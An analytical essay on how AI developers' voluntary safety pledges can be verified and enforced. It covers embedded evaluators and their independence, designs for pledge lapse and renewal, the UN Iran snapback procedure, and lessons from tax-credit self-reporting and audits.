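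Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought it might satisfy the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement without mentioning the September promise. A company that has made two overlapping pledges can easily certify that it has met the weaker one. Mowshowitz was more encouraged by OpenAI's later release of data on its models' perplexity over time, which outsiders would need to seriously discuss Pachocki's proposed limits.

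According to ITPro, the evaluators at OpenAI will study models, tests and safeguards, but none of their four assignments is to check whether the company has kept its public promises. An evaluator could do useful work, such as finding a flaw in a monitoring system, without ever checking when the company started a training run. If a developer wants embedded evaluators to support its self-certificates, it has to give them that task and the records to do it.

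### One evaluator in several companies

A pledge that depends on what rivals do needs an evaluator who can see inside more than one developer. METR is the closest the industry has to one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It now has agreements for embedded work at two of the four companies.

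With the companies' consent, METR could confirm that each had stayed under an agreed limit without telling any of them how far under. METR would need the same records from every developer, including a full account of computing power. If the pledge counted xAI as a rival, xAI, which was not among the four, would also have to take part. Until then, METR might know that two developers had stayed under the limit but be unable to confirm that the pledge's condition had been met.

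### Who pays and who appoints

METR depends on donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, but it does accept access to their models and free tokens for running them. Access may be worth more to a research organisation than a fee, because this kind of work is impossible without it. An evaluator may also worry that if it offends one company, others will turn it away.

In September, Gyges (2026) made a broader case against relying on METR, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought that METR would probably have to recuse itself from checking Anthropic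 if the independence rules for accountants applied.

METR's November reports partly answer this. METR published findings that Anthropic's public report had understated the company's acceleration, in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. An evaluator afraid of its host would probably have chosen a quieter time or softer words. But the objection about authority still stands. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but an AI developer can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

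Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic also requires evaluators to be independent and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company.

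This is worrying because of the size of the other business. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million from checking a developer's certificates and $50 million from selling it other services. Losing the client would cost the auditor 26 times what it earns from the audit. The auditor could protect that income without lying, by accepting a narrow scope or giving the developer the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

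Under the Accord, the company hires its own auditor and can presumably replace it. A better arrangement would weaken that power. An agency could pick the auditor from a list of qualified firms, and developers could pay into a common fund according to their size. The auditor could serve for three years and be dismissed early only for stated reasons, which it may answer in public. The government would not need to inspect models itself.

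### Requiring an audit or rewarding one

Illinois SB 315 relies on mandatory audits. These reach developers that would never volunteer for an audit and may need it most. But a mandatory audit can be a formality if the law lets the company choose a lenient auditor or define the scope. If the audit measures a developer against its own safety framework, the company can also make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

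In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would receive protection from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse their models.

This gives a company something to lose if it loses its certificate, which the Accord does not. It also means a government agency does not have to write detailed technical rules for systems that change every few months. Private certifiers could revise their standards faster and pay enough to attract people who understand the models.

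The reward limits how demanding the standards can be. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $200 million a year. It will accept certification that costs $50 million, including the cost of any product delays, but not $250 million. A standard that required a real slowdown at the frontier could easily cost developers more than the protection is worth, and the companies under the most competitive pressure would leave first. Mandatory audits don't have this limit, but they need a legislature willing to require them.

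Liability protection also removes one of the few existing reasons for a developer to be careful about misuse. In return, the public gets better safeguards if certifiers do their job, but it loses both the safeguards and the threat of lawsuits if certifiers compete for customers by being lenient. The proposal therefore depends on the government being willing to act against a bad certifier, even when that would suddenly expose several large companies to lawsuits. A legislature could reduce the risk by protecting certified developers only from ordinary negligence claims, so that a company that lied to its certifier would remain fully liable.

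### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

Outside checks cost little compared with the other expenses of frontier AI. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, which would fund about 142 years of one expert's work at an assumed $500,000 a year. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Checks would be a heavier expense for small developers, so an audit requirement should apply only to companies near the frontier.

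Delaying a release until an auditor finishes a report may cost a developer more than the auditor's fees. Most checks of a certificate don't require a delay, because they concern dates and records from a period that has already ended. If a pledge makes release depend on an outside finding, the developer does have to wait, and the pledge should allow time for this from the beginning.

Secrecy is a more difficult objection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that explaining what drove the speedup would show other developers how to achieve it. If that is right, full publication could increase the risk METR was studying.

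METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. This is enough for a reader who trusts METR, but other experts can't repeat the analysis. Even with that evidence, METR's estimate was uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR put the recent growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. When a pledge depends on whether that figure is above or below two, a second team with the same access would be valuable. The two teams could compare their work in private and publish only whether they agreed.

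Evaluators can also leak secrets or have them stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator becomes a more attractive target with each developer whose data it holds. Anthropic and OpenAI both have evaluators work on the company's own machines, which reduces this danger but lets the company watch what they look at.

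The shortage of experts may be the main limit for now. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and that six people with employee-level access also receive as many documents as an employee does. The same few organisations appear on most developers' lists, so each new agreement draws on the same staff.

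Six people can check a few specific pledges, even if they can't vouch for a whole company. An ordinary auditor can confirm that testers had a model for two months, that training began on a given date or that a board committee met. Specialists are needed to judge whether a model crossed a capability threshold or whether a job was really safety research. Developers could save much of the specialists' time by writing pledges that depend on dates and records wherever possible, and keeping those records in a form an accountant can follow.

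## How a pledge lapses automatically

An auditor can check a certificate only if the developer sends one. If the developer sends none, the terms of the pledge determine who bears the consequences. The four main designs differ in who gains when a developer stays silent.

| Design | What silence does | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | The pledge ends on the date, whatever the developer files | Any developer that wants to be free |
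| Expiry unless renewed | The silent developer's pledge ends | That developer, if the pledge costs more than its reputation for keeping it is worth |
| Loss of a benefit | The developer stays bound but loses the benefit | Competitors for the benefit, such as other bidders for a contract |
| Joint release | Every signatory's pledge ends | The signatory most eager to race |

### Ending on a date or an event

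Suppose the developer in the example promises two months of outside testing for each new model until 30 June 2028. It certifies every six months, and on 1 July 2028 the pledge lapses without the developer having to ask anyone or give a reason. Tax credits often have end dates like this, called sunsets, and a proposed credit for AI has one too.

The last certificate covers January to June 2028 but isn't due until 30 July, after the pledge has ended, so a developer that skipped the testing in those months could simply not file. The duty to certify, and any penalty for not certifying, therefore has to outlast the pledge by at least one filing date.

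The 2023 commitments have no fixed end date. In the White House text, the companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause doesn't specify which country's regulations count, how closely they have to match or who decides. It also covers all eight promises, although few legislatures would regulate red-teaming, watermarks and research on climate change together. If a law covered only red-teaming, companies could disagree about whether all the promises had lapsed or none had, and they wouldn't have to announce what they had concluded.

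The law that replaces a pledge may also require less than the pledge did. A company that had promised to use outside testers might consider that promise lapsed once a law required it to test with its own staff. To prevent this, the clause could end each promise separately, and only when a law that binds the company requires at least as much as that promise.

### Expiry unless renewed

Under a renewal rule, the hypothetical pledge would run for six months at a time. The chief executive would renew it for another six months by signing a certificate confirming that the company had kept the pledge. If the chief executive did not sign by the deadline, the pledge would lapse.

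Suppose the two months of testing cost the developer $40 million in delayed sales every six months. The developer can save that money by not renewing its pledge, without having to lie or announce anything. It would lose only some reputation, and perhaps not much if the deadline passes in a busy week.

Developers will tend to renew pledges that are easy to keep and drop those that are burdensome. A long record of renewals is therefore weak evidence that a developer would renew a pledge once it became burdensome.

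Automatic renewal would fix much of this. The pledge would continue unless the developer gave notice, as many software subscriptions do, so the developer could still leave but would have to do so openly.

### Losing the benefit but not the duty

Now suppose that a current certificate makes a developer eligible for government contracts that earn it $60 million every six months. A developer that doesn't file loses the contracts and still owes the two months of testing. An honest developer will file, because a certificate costs very little to prepare. A developer that skipped the testing has saved $40 million but must either give up the $60 million or sign a false certificate. If a false certificate is likely to be caught, keeping the pledge is the cheapest choice. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets American companies receive personal data from Europe, also makes a benefit depend on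 annual renewal.

The benefit gives a developer reason to keep its pledge only while keeping it costs less than the benefit is worth. If a rival's launch raises the cost of a two-month delay to $90 million, the developer does better to skip the testing and give up the contracts. Critics can still point out that it broke its promise, but it faces no further penalty. A benefit that grows with the company's business, such as access to all government contracts, would keep the developer to its pledge for longer than one worth a fixed sum.

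### The Iran snapback

Under a 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators wanted a way to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. Normally, this would have required nine votes in the fifteen-member Security Council, and any of the five permanent members, including Russia and China, could have vetoed it.

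Resolution 2231 avoided this problem by having the Council vote on whether to continue the relief. The full text, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out the procedure, known as snapback:

1. A state that participates in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
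2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
3. If the complaining state reports before the 30 days are up that the problem is resolved, the relief continues.
4. Otherwise, unless the Council has adopted the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

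A single veto could therefore restore the sanctions. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto" (Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*).

France, Germany and Britain triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the UN Security Council rejected a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief, with four votes in favour, including Russia's and China's, nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). Another attempt to extend the relief failed a week later (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, 2025), and the earlier resolutions came back into force on 28 September (Arms Control Association, *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*).

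The sanctions returned without a new consensus, but only after a long delay. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) cites international inspectors' finding that Iran had stopped implementing its nuclear commitments in February 2021. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium later reached nearly 50 times the agreed limit. Snapback requires a state to accuse another of a breach, and for more than four years no state took the final step of triggering it. A rule triggered by a missing certificate could work much faster because it would not depend on an accusation.

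Part of the delay came from an initial stage for settling disputes. It was supposed to take up to 35 days, according to Security Council Report (2025), a nonprofit that follows the Council. The three European countries began it in January 2020, but Sievers and Daws note that the time limit was extended later that month without a new deadline. An AI pledge that allows time to settle disputes about a certificate should also cap any extension.

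The parties also disagreed about who could start the procedure. The United States left the agreement in 2018 but argued in a letter published by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution still gave it the right to trigger snapback. European governments thought the United States had stopped being a participant when it left. An AI pledge with a similar clause should specify whether a developer that has withdrawn can still accuse the others.

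The resolution also had an end date, 18 October 2025, after which the old sanctions could not have returned. Because the procedure takes 30 days, a notification made much after 18 September would have been too late. China, Iran and Russia maintain that the snapback was invalid and that the resolution expired in October, while the three European countries maintain that the sanctions are back. The sanctions could return formally without anyone's agreement, but they work less well if major powers refuse to recognise them.

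Losing a benefit can also give a party a reason to abandon its commitments. Iran declared in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honoring the nuclear agreement. A developer that loses its contracts might argue the same, so its pledge should state that the duty continues even if the benefit ends.

### When one failure releases everyone

Joint release is an automatic version of a rival-conditional pledge. Suppose six developers, the number that signed the White House Accord, each send a certificate to the same recipient every quarter. If any certificate is missing at the deadline, all six developers are released from the pledge. This protects a developer from holding back while a rival races. It also gives each developer a reason to file, because not filing would release the others too.

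The pledge could easily lapse by accident, even if every company intends to keep it. Suppose each company has a 2 percent chance per quarter of missing a certificate, perhaps because the signer is ill or someone sends the wrong file. The companies owe 24 certificates a year, so the chance that all of them arrive is 0.98²⁴, or about 62 percent. If companies fix nine in ten misses during a cure period, the chance of an unfixed miss falls to 0.2 percent per certificate, and the chance that the pledge survives the year rises to 0.998²⁴, or about 95 percent.

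The last column of the table has no cure period but ends the pledge only if at least two companies miss the same deadline.

| Time | One miss ends the pledge | One miss ends it, but a cure period repairs 90% of misses | Two misses in the same quarter end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62% | 95% | 98% |
| 3 years | 23% | 87% | 93% |
| 5 years | 9% | 79% | 89% |

These figures assume that accidents at different companies are unrelated. If the recipient's website failed on the day of the deadline, several certificates could be late at once, and the two-miss rule would protect the pledge less than the table suggests.

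Two percent may also be too low if filing late has no consequences. Countries in the Paris climate agreement were due to submit new plans in February 2025. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that only 57 of the 194 parties had done so by September. Joint release would have ended the agreement in February, although most of the 137 late parties probably did not want to leave it.

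A cure period doesn't help if a company misses the deadline on purpose. If each of the six companies has a 5 percent chance per year of deciding to race, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. That company can free itself from the pledge by sending nothing, then blame a clerical error. This also frees its rivals, so the tactic suits a company that is already ahead or has secretly prepared for the race.

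Treaties have ended in similar ways. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, let any party end it for all of them by giving notice, and Japan did so. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Anthropic cited as proof that verification can work, had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

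A safer version would let each of the other developers choose whether to leave but keep the silent one bound, so that a developer could no longer free itself by staying silent. The others would still be protected from holding back alone, but they could ignore a silence that was plainly accidental.

### Cure periods, notice and reasons

A 30-day cure period gives a developer time to send a late certificate, but it can't fix every breach. If the developer promised testers eight weeks with a model before its release and gave them only six, it can't give back the other two. The recipient should confirm that a late certificate is complete, because the developer has an interest in saying that it is. Similarly, under Resolution 2231, only the complaining state, not Iran, can stop the 30-day clock by reporting that the problem is resolved. A limit of one cure every two years would keep a developer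 from treating the extra month as its normal deadline.

Under joint release, a cure period also gives a cheat more time before rivals respond. In the repeated game described earlier, where rivals discovered cheating after one quarter, restraint was the better choice if the temptation to cheat was at most nine times the value of restraint. If rivals have to wait another month before responding, the limit falls to about 6.6. This reduction is modest given that the cure period raises the pledge's chance of surviving a year from 62 to 95 percent.

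Partial lapse means that only some of the promises or benefits end. If a rival stops testing its models, a developer may have a good reason to stop delaying its own models, but no more reason to leave its model weights unguarded. Resolution 2231 makes similar distinctions. After the sanctions return, exemptions remain for work such as modernising Iran's Arak reactor to an agreed design. Contracts that businesses signed with Iran during the sanctions relief don't retroactively become violations if they complied with the agreement. An agency that withdrew a developer's eligibility for new contracts could likewise keep using the systems it had already bought, which would make officials less reluctant to apply the penalty.

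A developer that wants to leave openly should give notice and keep certifying until the notice runs out. Finke recommends four months' notice for states leaving an agreement to limit AI. He reasons that if a state outside the agreement started building a data centre that could match the leading members, the members would need to be able to leave before it was finished. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. Four months' notice is fairly short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86. A developer that already has the chips could begin training the day its notice ended, so rivals and officials would need to prepare before then.

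Some arms control treaties also require a state that leaves to describe the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. This hasn't stopped states from leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing terrorists and rogue states. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still don't recognise its withdrawal. Requiring an explanation is nevertheless worthwhile for an AI pledge, because outsiders can test the stated reason against what the developer does next. The pledge could read:

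> Each promise in this pledge continues until our chief executive ends it by publishing a signed notice four months in advance. The notice must state which promises will end, what has changed since our last certificate, and which models in development this affects. A missing certificate does not end any of our promises, but if we do not supply it within 30 days of the deadline, we lose eligibility for new government contracts until we do.

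### The case for an end date

Companies sign more readily if they know when a promise will end, because they can estimate its burden and won't be stuck with a rule that has stopped making sense. A capability test written in 2026 may be useless by 2028, and an approaching end date forces someone to review it. Finke adds that anyone can check whether a date has passed, and that many treaties have used fixed terms. He also thinks states are more likely to break an agreement if it leaves them no plausible way out.

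A date doesn't show whether AI has become safer, so Finke rates fixed time limits low on accuracy. If developers are confident that a limit will end, they can prepare to expand as soon as it does. With an end date, lobbyists also know exactly when to press governments not to renew the limit.

A fixed end date also weakens deterrence before the agreement expires. If rivals need a year to discover cheating, a developer that starts to cheat eleven months before the end date won't be caught until the agreement is already over. If everyone expects cheating in the final year, the threat to end the agreement deters less in the year before. Deciding on renewal well before the end date would help, because developers would know whether they still had an agreement to lose. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, got its five-year extension only days before it was due to expire.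 Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since ended.

A company may also be giving up far more by the end of a pledge than when it signed. Two years into the pause in Gan's example, each country was holding back four times as much research capacity as at the start. If the same happens to developers, they will have the most to gain from refusing to renew just as the pledge expires.

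This is a strong objection to putting end dates on promises to delay or limit development. It matters much less for a promise to publish test results, because the burden of publishing stays about the same each year, or for a short delay like Anthropic's six weeks, which is meant to achieve its purpose before it ends. If the worry is that a test will become outdated, the end date can apply to the test alone, and the old test can stay in force until the company adopts a new one.

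Finke tries to get the advantages of an end date without making the outcome depend only on the date. His example is an agreement between NATO members and China to cap the computing power used to train a model. The cap would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address the dangers of AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

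Finke modelled this partly on the 1985 convention to protect the ozone layer, whose members committed mainly to research and agreed on binding cuts two years later. His plan has the advantage of imposing the restrictions first. But the extension requires agreement, so a state that wants to race can refuse both the proposed conditions and the extra two years, and the cap disappears. Finke suggests letting a subset of members approve the move to the next phase, which would make deadlock less likely.

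The snapback procedure suggests a stricter alternative, in which the cap stays unless the members vote to lift it. A deadlock would then keep the cap in place, and states that wanted to continue would have to persuade the others that continuing was safe. Fewer states would probably sign such an agreement, and those that did would need a way to leave if an outsider caught up. Finke's four months' notice would allow this, as long as one state's departure didn't release the rest.

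## How tax incentives check what claimants report

A developer that would lose a benefit by not filing a certificate has a reason to file one, but the certificate may be false. Tax authorities face the same problem with every credit and exemption they offer. They accept most claims on the claimant's own figures, check some of them later, and recover money from claimants who weren't entitled to it. Compliance ranges from nearly perfect to very poor, depending largely on what the authority can learn without relying on the claimant.

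### A claim from filing to recapture

Under self-assessment, a company that claims, say, a $10 million federal research credit decides for itself which of its projects count as research, adds up the qualifying costs, and subtracts the credit from the tax it owes. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) usually accepts the figure without looking at the projects.

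A company that claims the research tax credit keeps the payroll records, contracts and project notes that support its claim. It sends the IRS few of them, but if the IRS asks, the company generally has to prove that it was entitled to the credit. It can lose the credit if its records are poor, even if it did the research. With most AI pledges, by contrast, an outsider who suspects a breach has to find the evidence.

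The IRS audits only some returns. It normally has three years from filing to demand more tax, though there is no time limit for fraud. For large companies, it uses risk analysis to choose which items on a selected return to examine, according to a letter from TIGTA (2020), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. If the examiner concludes that the projects weren't research, the IRS disallows the credit. The company can appeal within the IRS and then go to court.

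If the company loses, it owes the $10 million plus interest, about $2.3 million over three years at 7 percent a year. It may also owe a penalty, typically 20 percent of the unpaid tax for carelessness and 75 percent for fraud. By the deterrence formula given earlier, a 20 percent penalty discourages a false claim only if the chance of detection is above 83 percent, and a 75 percent penalty only if it is above 57 percent. The IRS audits a far smaller share of returns than either, so penalties alone can't explain why most taxpayers report as honestly as they do.

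Recapture, or clawback, applies when a claim was correct at first but the claimant later stops meeting the conditions. For example, a business that takes the federal investment credit for equipment has to keep the equipment for five years. If it sells within the first year, it repays the whole credit, and the share falls by a fifth with each full year. A business that sold in the third year would repay $6 million of a $10 million credit.

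### Why paying first suits spending better than conduct

Paying first and checking later works fairly well for a research budget because spending leaves records in several places. The company's payroll shows what it paid an engineer, the engineer's tax return shows the same wages, and a bank has a record of the transfer. An auditor can still reconstruct what happened three years later. The government can also correct an overpayment. If a company received $10 million too much, it can return the money with interest, which leaves the Treasury roughly where it would have been.

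This approach is much less suited to safe conduct. If a developer received a tax benefit for keeping each new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, as Anthropic has said it will, the IRS would have to work out from a log what each job was for. If it found three years later that the company had broken the rule, the company could repay the benefit, but the model would already have helped to build several successors. And if a developer had skipped the safeguards on a model that then helped someone make a weapon, recovering the money would not help the victims.

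Checking claims before paying them makes honest claimants wait, and a small company may need the money for next year's research. The IRS would also need many more examiners to approve every claim in advance. The wait matters less when the claimants are a few large AI developers.

### A tax credit for AI safety research

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, published in March 2025 by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. The credit would make such research cheaper for companies under pressure to release products. The paper gives the example of OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023 but disbanded the team less than a year later.

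To qualify, a developer would have to:

- spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before
- publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them
- maintain and update a public safety framework

The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult other agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years. The group thought this would give companies enough time to plan investments and would encourage a review. The group wanted Congress to include the credit in that year's budget act, but the act became law in July without it.

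Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* uses the example of an imaginary developer, Matrix, with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in qualifying research, 25% of which is $10 million. A $10 million tax credit would reduce Matrix's tax by that amount, but Haykel describes the $10 million as a "tax-exempt portion" of income, which is worth much less.

| | No incentive | $10 million credit | $10 million of exempt income |
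|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable income | $1 billion | $1 billion | $990 million |
| Tax at 21% | $210 million | $210 million | $207.9 million |
| Credit | None | $10 million | None |
| Tax owed | $210 million | $200 million | $207.9 million |
| Saving | None | $10 million | $2.1 million |

The credit would cover a quarter of the research cost, while the exemption would cover only about 5 percent. The group probably intended a credit, since it uses that term throughout, but anyone drafting a bill would have to specify which one applies.

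Neither version helps a developer that is losing money and so owes no tax. For such companies, Haykel suggests a refundable credit, which the government pays in cash, or one that they can transfer or trade. A refundable credit would reach more developers but would be harder to recover, because a company that is losing money may have spent the cash by the time an audit ends.

The rule about the previous year's spending also needs tightening. If Matrix spent $36 million last year and $40 million this year, a credit on all of this year's research would be worth $10 million, while a credit on the increase alone would be worth $1 million. Haykel's example applies the rate to the whole sum, so the previous year's spending seems to be a minimum that a developer has to exceed. A company could then get the full credit by spending one dollar more than the year before, and would lose all of it by spending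 one dollar less.

A credit on the increase alone would avoid this cliff but could reward uneven spending. A developer that alternated between spending $20 million and $40 million a year would collect $5 million every second year, even though its average spending never rose. One version of the existing research credit compares spending with the average of the previous three years, so a developer gains less from a single low year.

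The credit could also pay for research that companies already plan to do. Anthropic, for example, plans to spend at least $1 billion on safety over five years. It would receive $250 million in credits if that spending rose every year and all of it qualified.

### What the IRS could and couldn't check

The IRS has plenty of experience with the proposal's financial conditions. The others would require it to judge research and safety practices.

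| Condition | What the IRS could confirm | What it would struggle to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying research | That the company paid the staff and suppliers | That the work was safety research |
| More spending than last year | That the total rose | That the company did more research instead of relabelling work it already did |
| Published findings | That papers appeared, and when | That the company didn't leave out its most important findings |
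| Public safety framework | That the document exists and covers the required topics | That the company follows it |

The last condition comes closest to a safety pledge, but it is also the weakest. The proposal lists what a framework must contain, including security protocols and procedures for responding to incidents. Haykel's list adds if-then commitments about dangerous capabilities. Neither requires the developer to follow its framework, so a company that ignored it could still claim the credit as long as it kept the document public and up to date. The proposal also has no recapture rule and no audits beyond those the IRS normally does.

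Relabelled research would be a problem from the first year. The eight qualifying areas include alignment, fairness, transparency and "effective human-AI interaction paradigms", a phrase that could cover much ordinary product design. Suppose a developer spent $30 million on safety research last year. This year it moves 40 people, who train models to follow instructions more reliably, from its product budget to its alignment budget. They cost $20 million, and their work doesn't change. Reported safety spending rises to $50 million, and the developer earns a credit of $12.5 million if the credit applies to all of that spending, or $5 million if it applies only to the increase.

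Every payroll record in that claim would be accurate, and the developer could defend the alignment label, as Anthropic could defend it for the disputed jobs in the 14-day example.

The existing research credit partly addresses this by requiring companies that measure their spending against earlier years to calculate those years on the same basis as the current one. Under that rule, the 40 people would count in both years, so spending would be $50 million in each and the developer would get nothing. A company could still claim for a new team that it had planned to hire anyway and simply called an alignment team.

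Computing power is similarly hard to price when a developer owns its chips. A cloud provider's invoice shows the price of rented chips, but a developer using its own has to put a price on the chip-hours itself. Ten million chip-hours might cost a developer $15 million to supply but $30 million to rent, and using the rental price would raise a 25 percent credit by $3.75 million. A bill would have to set the method, preferably using the developer's actual cost.

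### Income that somebody else reports

The best evidence on self-reporting comes from the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) put it at $696 billion, or 15 percent of the tax due. Most of the gap, $539 billion, came from people and companies that filed on time but understated their tax.

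Individuals tend to misreport less of their income when someone else also reports it to the IRS. They misreport 1 percent of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. They misreport 6 percent of income such as interest and pensions, which a bank or other payer reports without withholding tax, and 55 percent of income with little or no outside reporting, such as a sole trader's profits.

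The IRS projected that people would understate their tax by $9 billion on wages and by $179 billion on income with little or no outside reporting. People report both kinds of income on the same return, signed under the same penalty of perjury, so the signature can't account for the difference.

Outside reporting probably doesn't account for all of it either. Sole traders differ from employees in other ways, and their expenses give them more room for honest mistakes. The three percentages come from the tax years 2014 to 2016, and the 2022 projections largely assume that behaviour hasn't changed since then. The IRS acknowledges that it lacks the data to measure corporate tax fully, which seriously limits how far the results apply to AI developers.

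The next update to the IRS's tax gap estimates was due in autumn 2025. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS still lists it as delayed while its chief executive reviews the methods. Johnson oversaw the 2024 study at the IRS and has an interest in defending the estimates, but he is right that the delay will make it harder to measure the effect of recent staff cuts. The Tax Policy Center (2026) reports that the workforce is back to the size it was before Congress gave the IRS extra money in 2022, while its duties have grown immensely.

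A Danish experiment gives better evidence of how checking affects reporting. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

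The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported but substantial evasion on income that people had reported themselves. Because third parties reported most income in Denmark, evasion was modest overall. Prior audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, which people were already declaring almost in full.

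The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, so it shows that checking caused people to report more income. This supports random checks of AI developers' certificates, especially where the developer is the only source of the information. But the subjects were individual Danes, and a large company may respond differently. It has lawyers to defend a reading of the rules that favors it, and fear of an audit may lead it to prepare better arguments instead of changing what it claims.

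Third-party reports work partly because the third party often has an interest in telling the truth. An employer deducts wages from its own taxable profit, so hiding an employee's pay would increase the employer's tax. Only some of an AI developer's partners have a similar reason to report accurately. A cloud provider has to account for the revenue from renting out its chips, and an independent testing organisation has its reputation to protect. Google, however, runs its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so no supplier has bills that could be used to check most of its computing use.

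### Carbon-capture credits without approved plans

Good outside records help only if someone consults them. Since 2008, section 45Q of the US tax code has offered a tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. To claim the credit in the 2010s, a company needed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve its plan for monitoring, reporting and verifying the storage. The EPA posted every approved plan on its website.

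In 2019 Senator Robert Menendez asked why companies were claiming credits for much more carbon than they had reported to the EPA. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration replied the following April that 672 taxpayers had claimed just over $1 billion between 2010 and 2019, and that ten of them accounted for 99.9 percent of it. Those ten had claimed $893.9 million, or 87 percent of the total, in years when they had no approved plan.

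The ten taxpayers had made 25 such claims, counting each year's claim separately. By early 2020 the IRS had examined 17 and disallowed 14 in full. Those 14 were worth about $531 million, and the remaining claims about $363 million.

Whether a company had an approved plan was about as easy to check as a tax condition can be, because the answer was yes or no, the EPA had already done the technical work, and the list of approved plans was public. But examiners had no instructions to coordinate with the EPA, either in the IRS manual or in the guidance for the tax form. The IRS also had no duty to tell the EPA what companies were claiming. If the form had required the number of an approved plan, a clerk could have stopped most of the money before it went out.

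Some of the ten companies in TIGTA's finding may have stored all the carbon they claimed, but without an approved plan nobody had independently verified it. Outsiders couldn't identify the companies, because federal law keeps tax returns confidential and the letter named none of them. By February 2024, Taxpayers for Common Sense (2024), a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, was complaining that there had been no further updates on the investigation.

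The rules now offer alternatives to EPA approval. Some claimants can use an independently certified report that follows an international standard, according to the Carbon Capture Coalition (2025), which represents companies and other supporters of the technology. This option matters more now because the EPA proposed in September 2025 to scrap most of its greenhouse-gas reporting, including the monitoring plans. *IRS Issues Safe Harbor for Section 45Q Carbon Capture Credits* (Smithson, Abazari and Wussow, 2026) describes the result as a compliance gap, since companies need the reports to claim the credit.

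The IRS filled the gap for 2025 by letting companies submit an annual report to a qualified independent engineer or geologist. According to KPMG's *Notice 2026-1* (2025), this person must certify that the storage meets the EPA's requirements as they stood on 31 December 2025. The Treasury later extended the arrangement until it issues new guidance, and companies can also rely on it for recapture. But Steptoe's *Treasury Expands and Extends Section 45Q Subpart RR Safe Harbor* notes that nothing yet replaces the EPA's approval of new plans.

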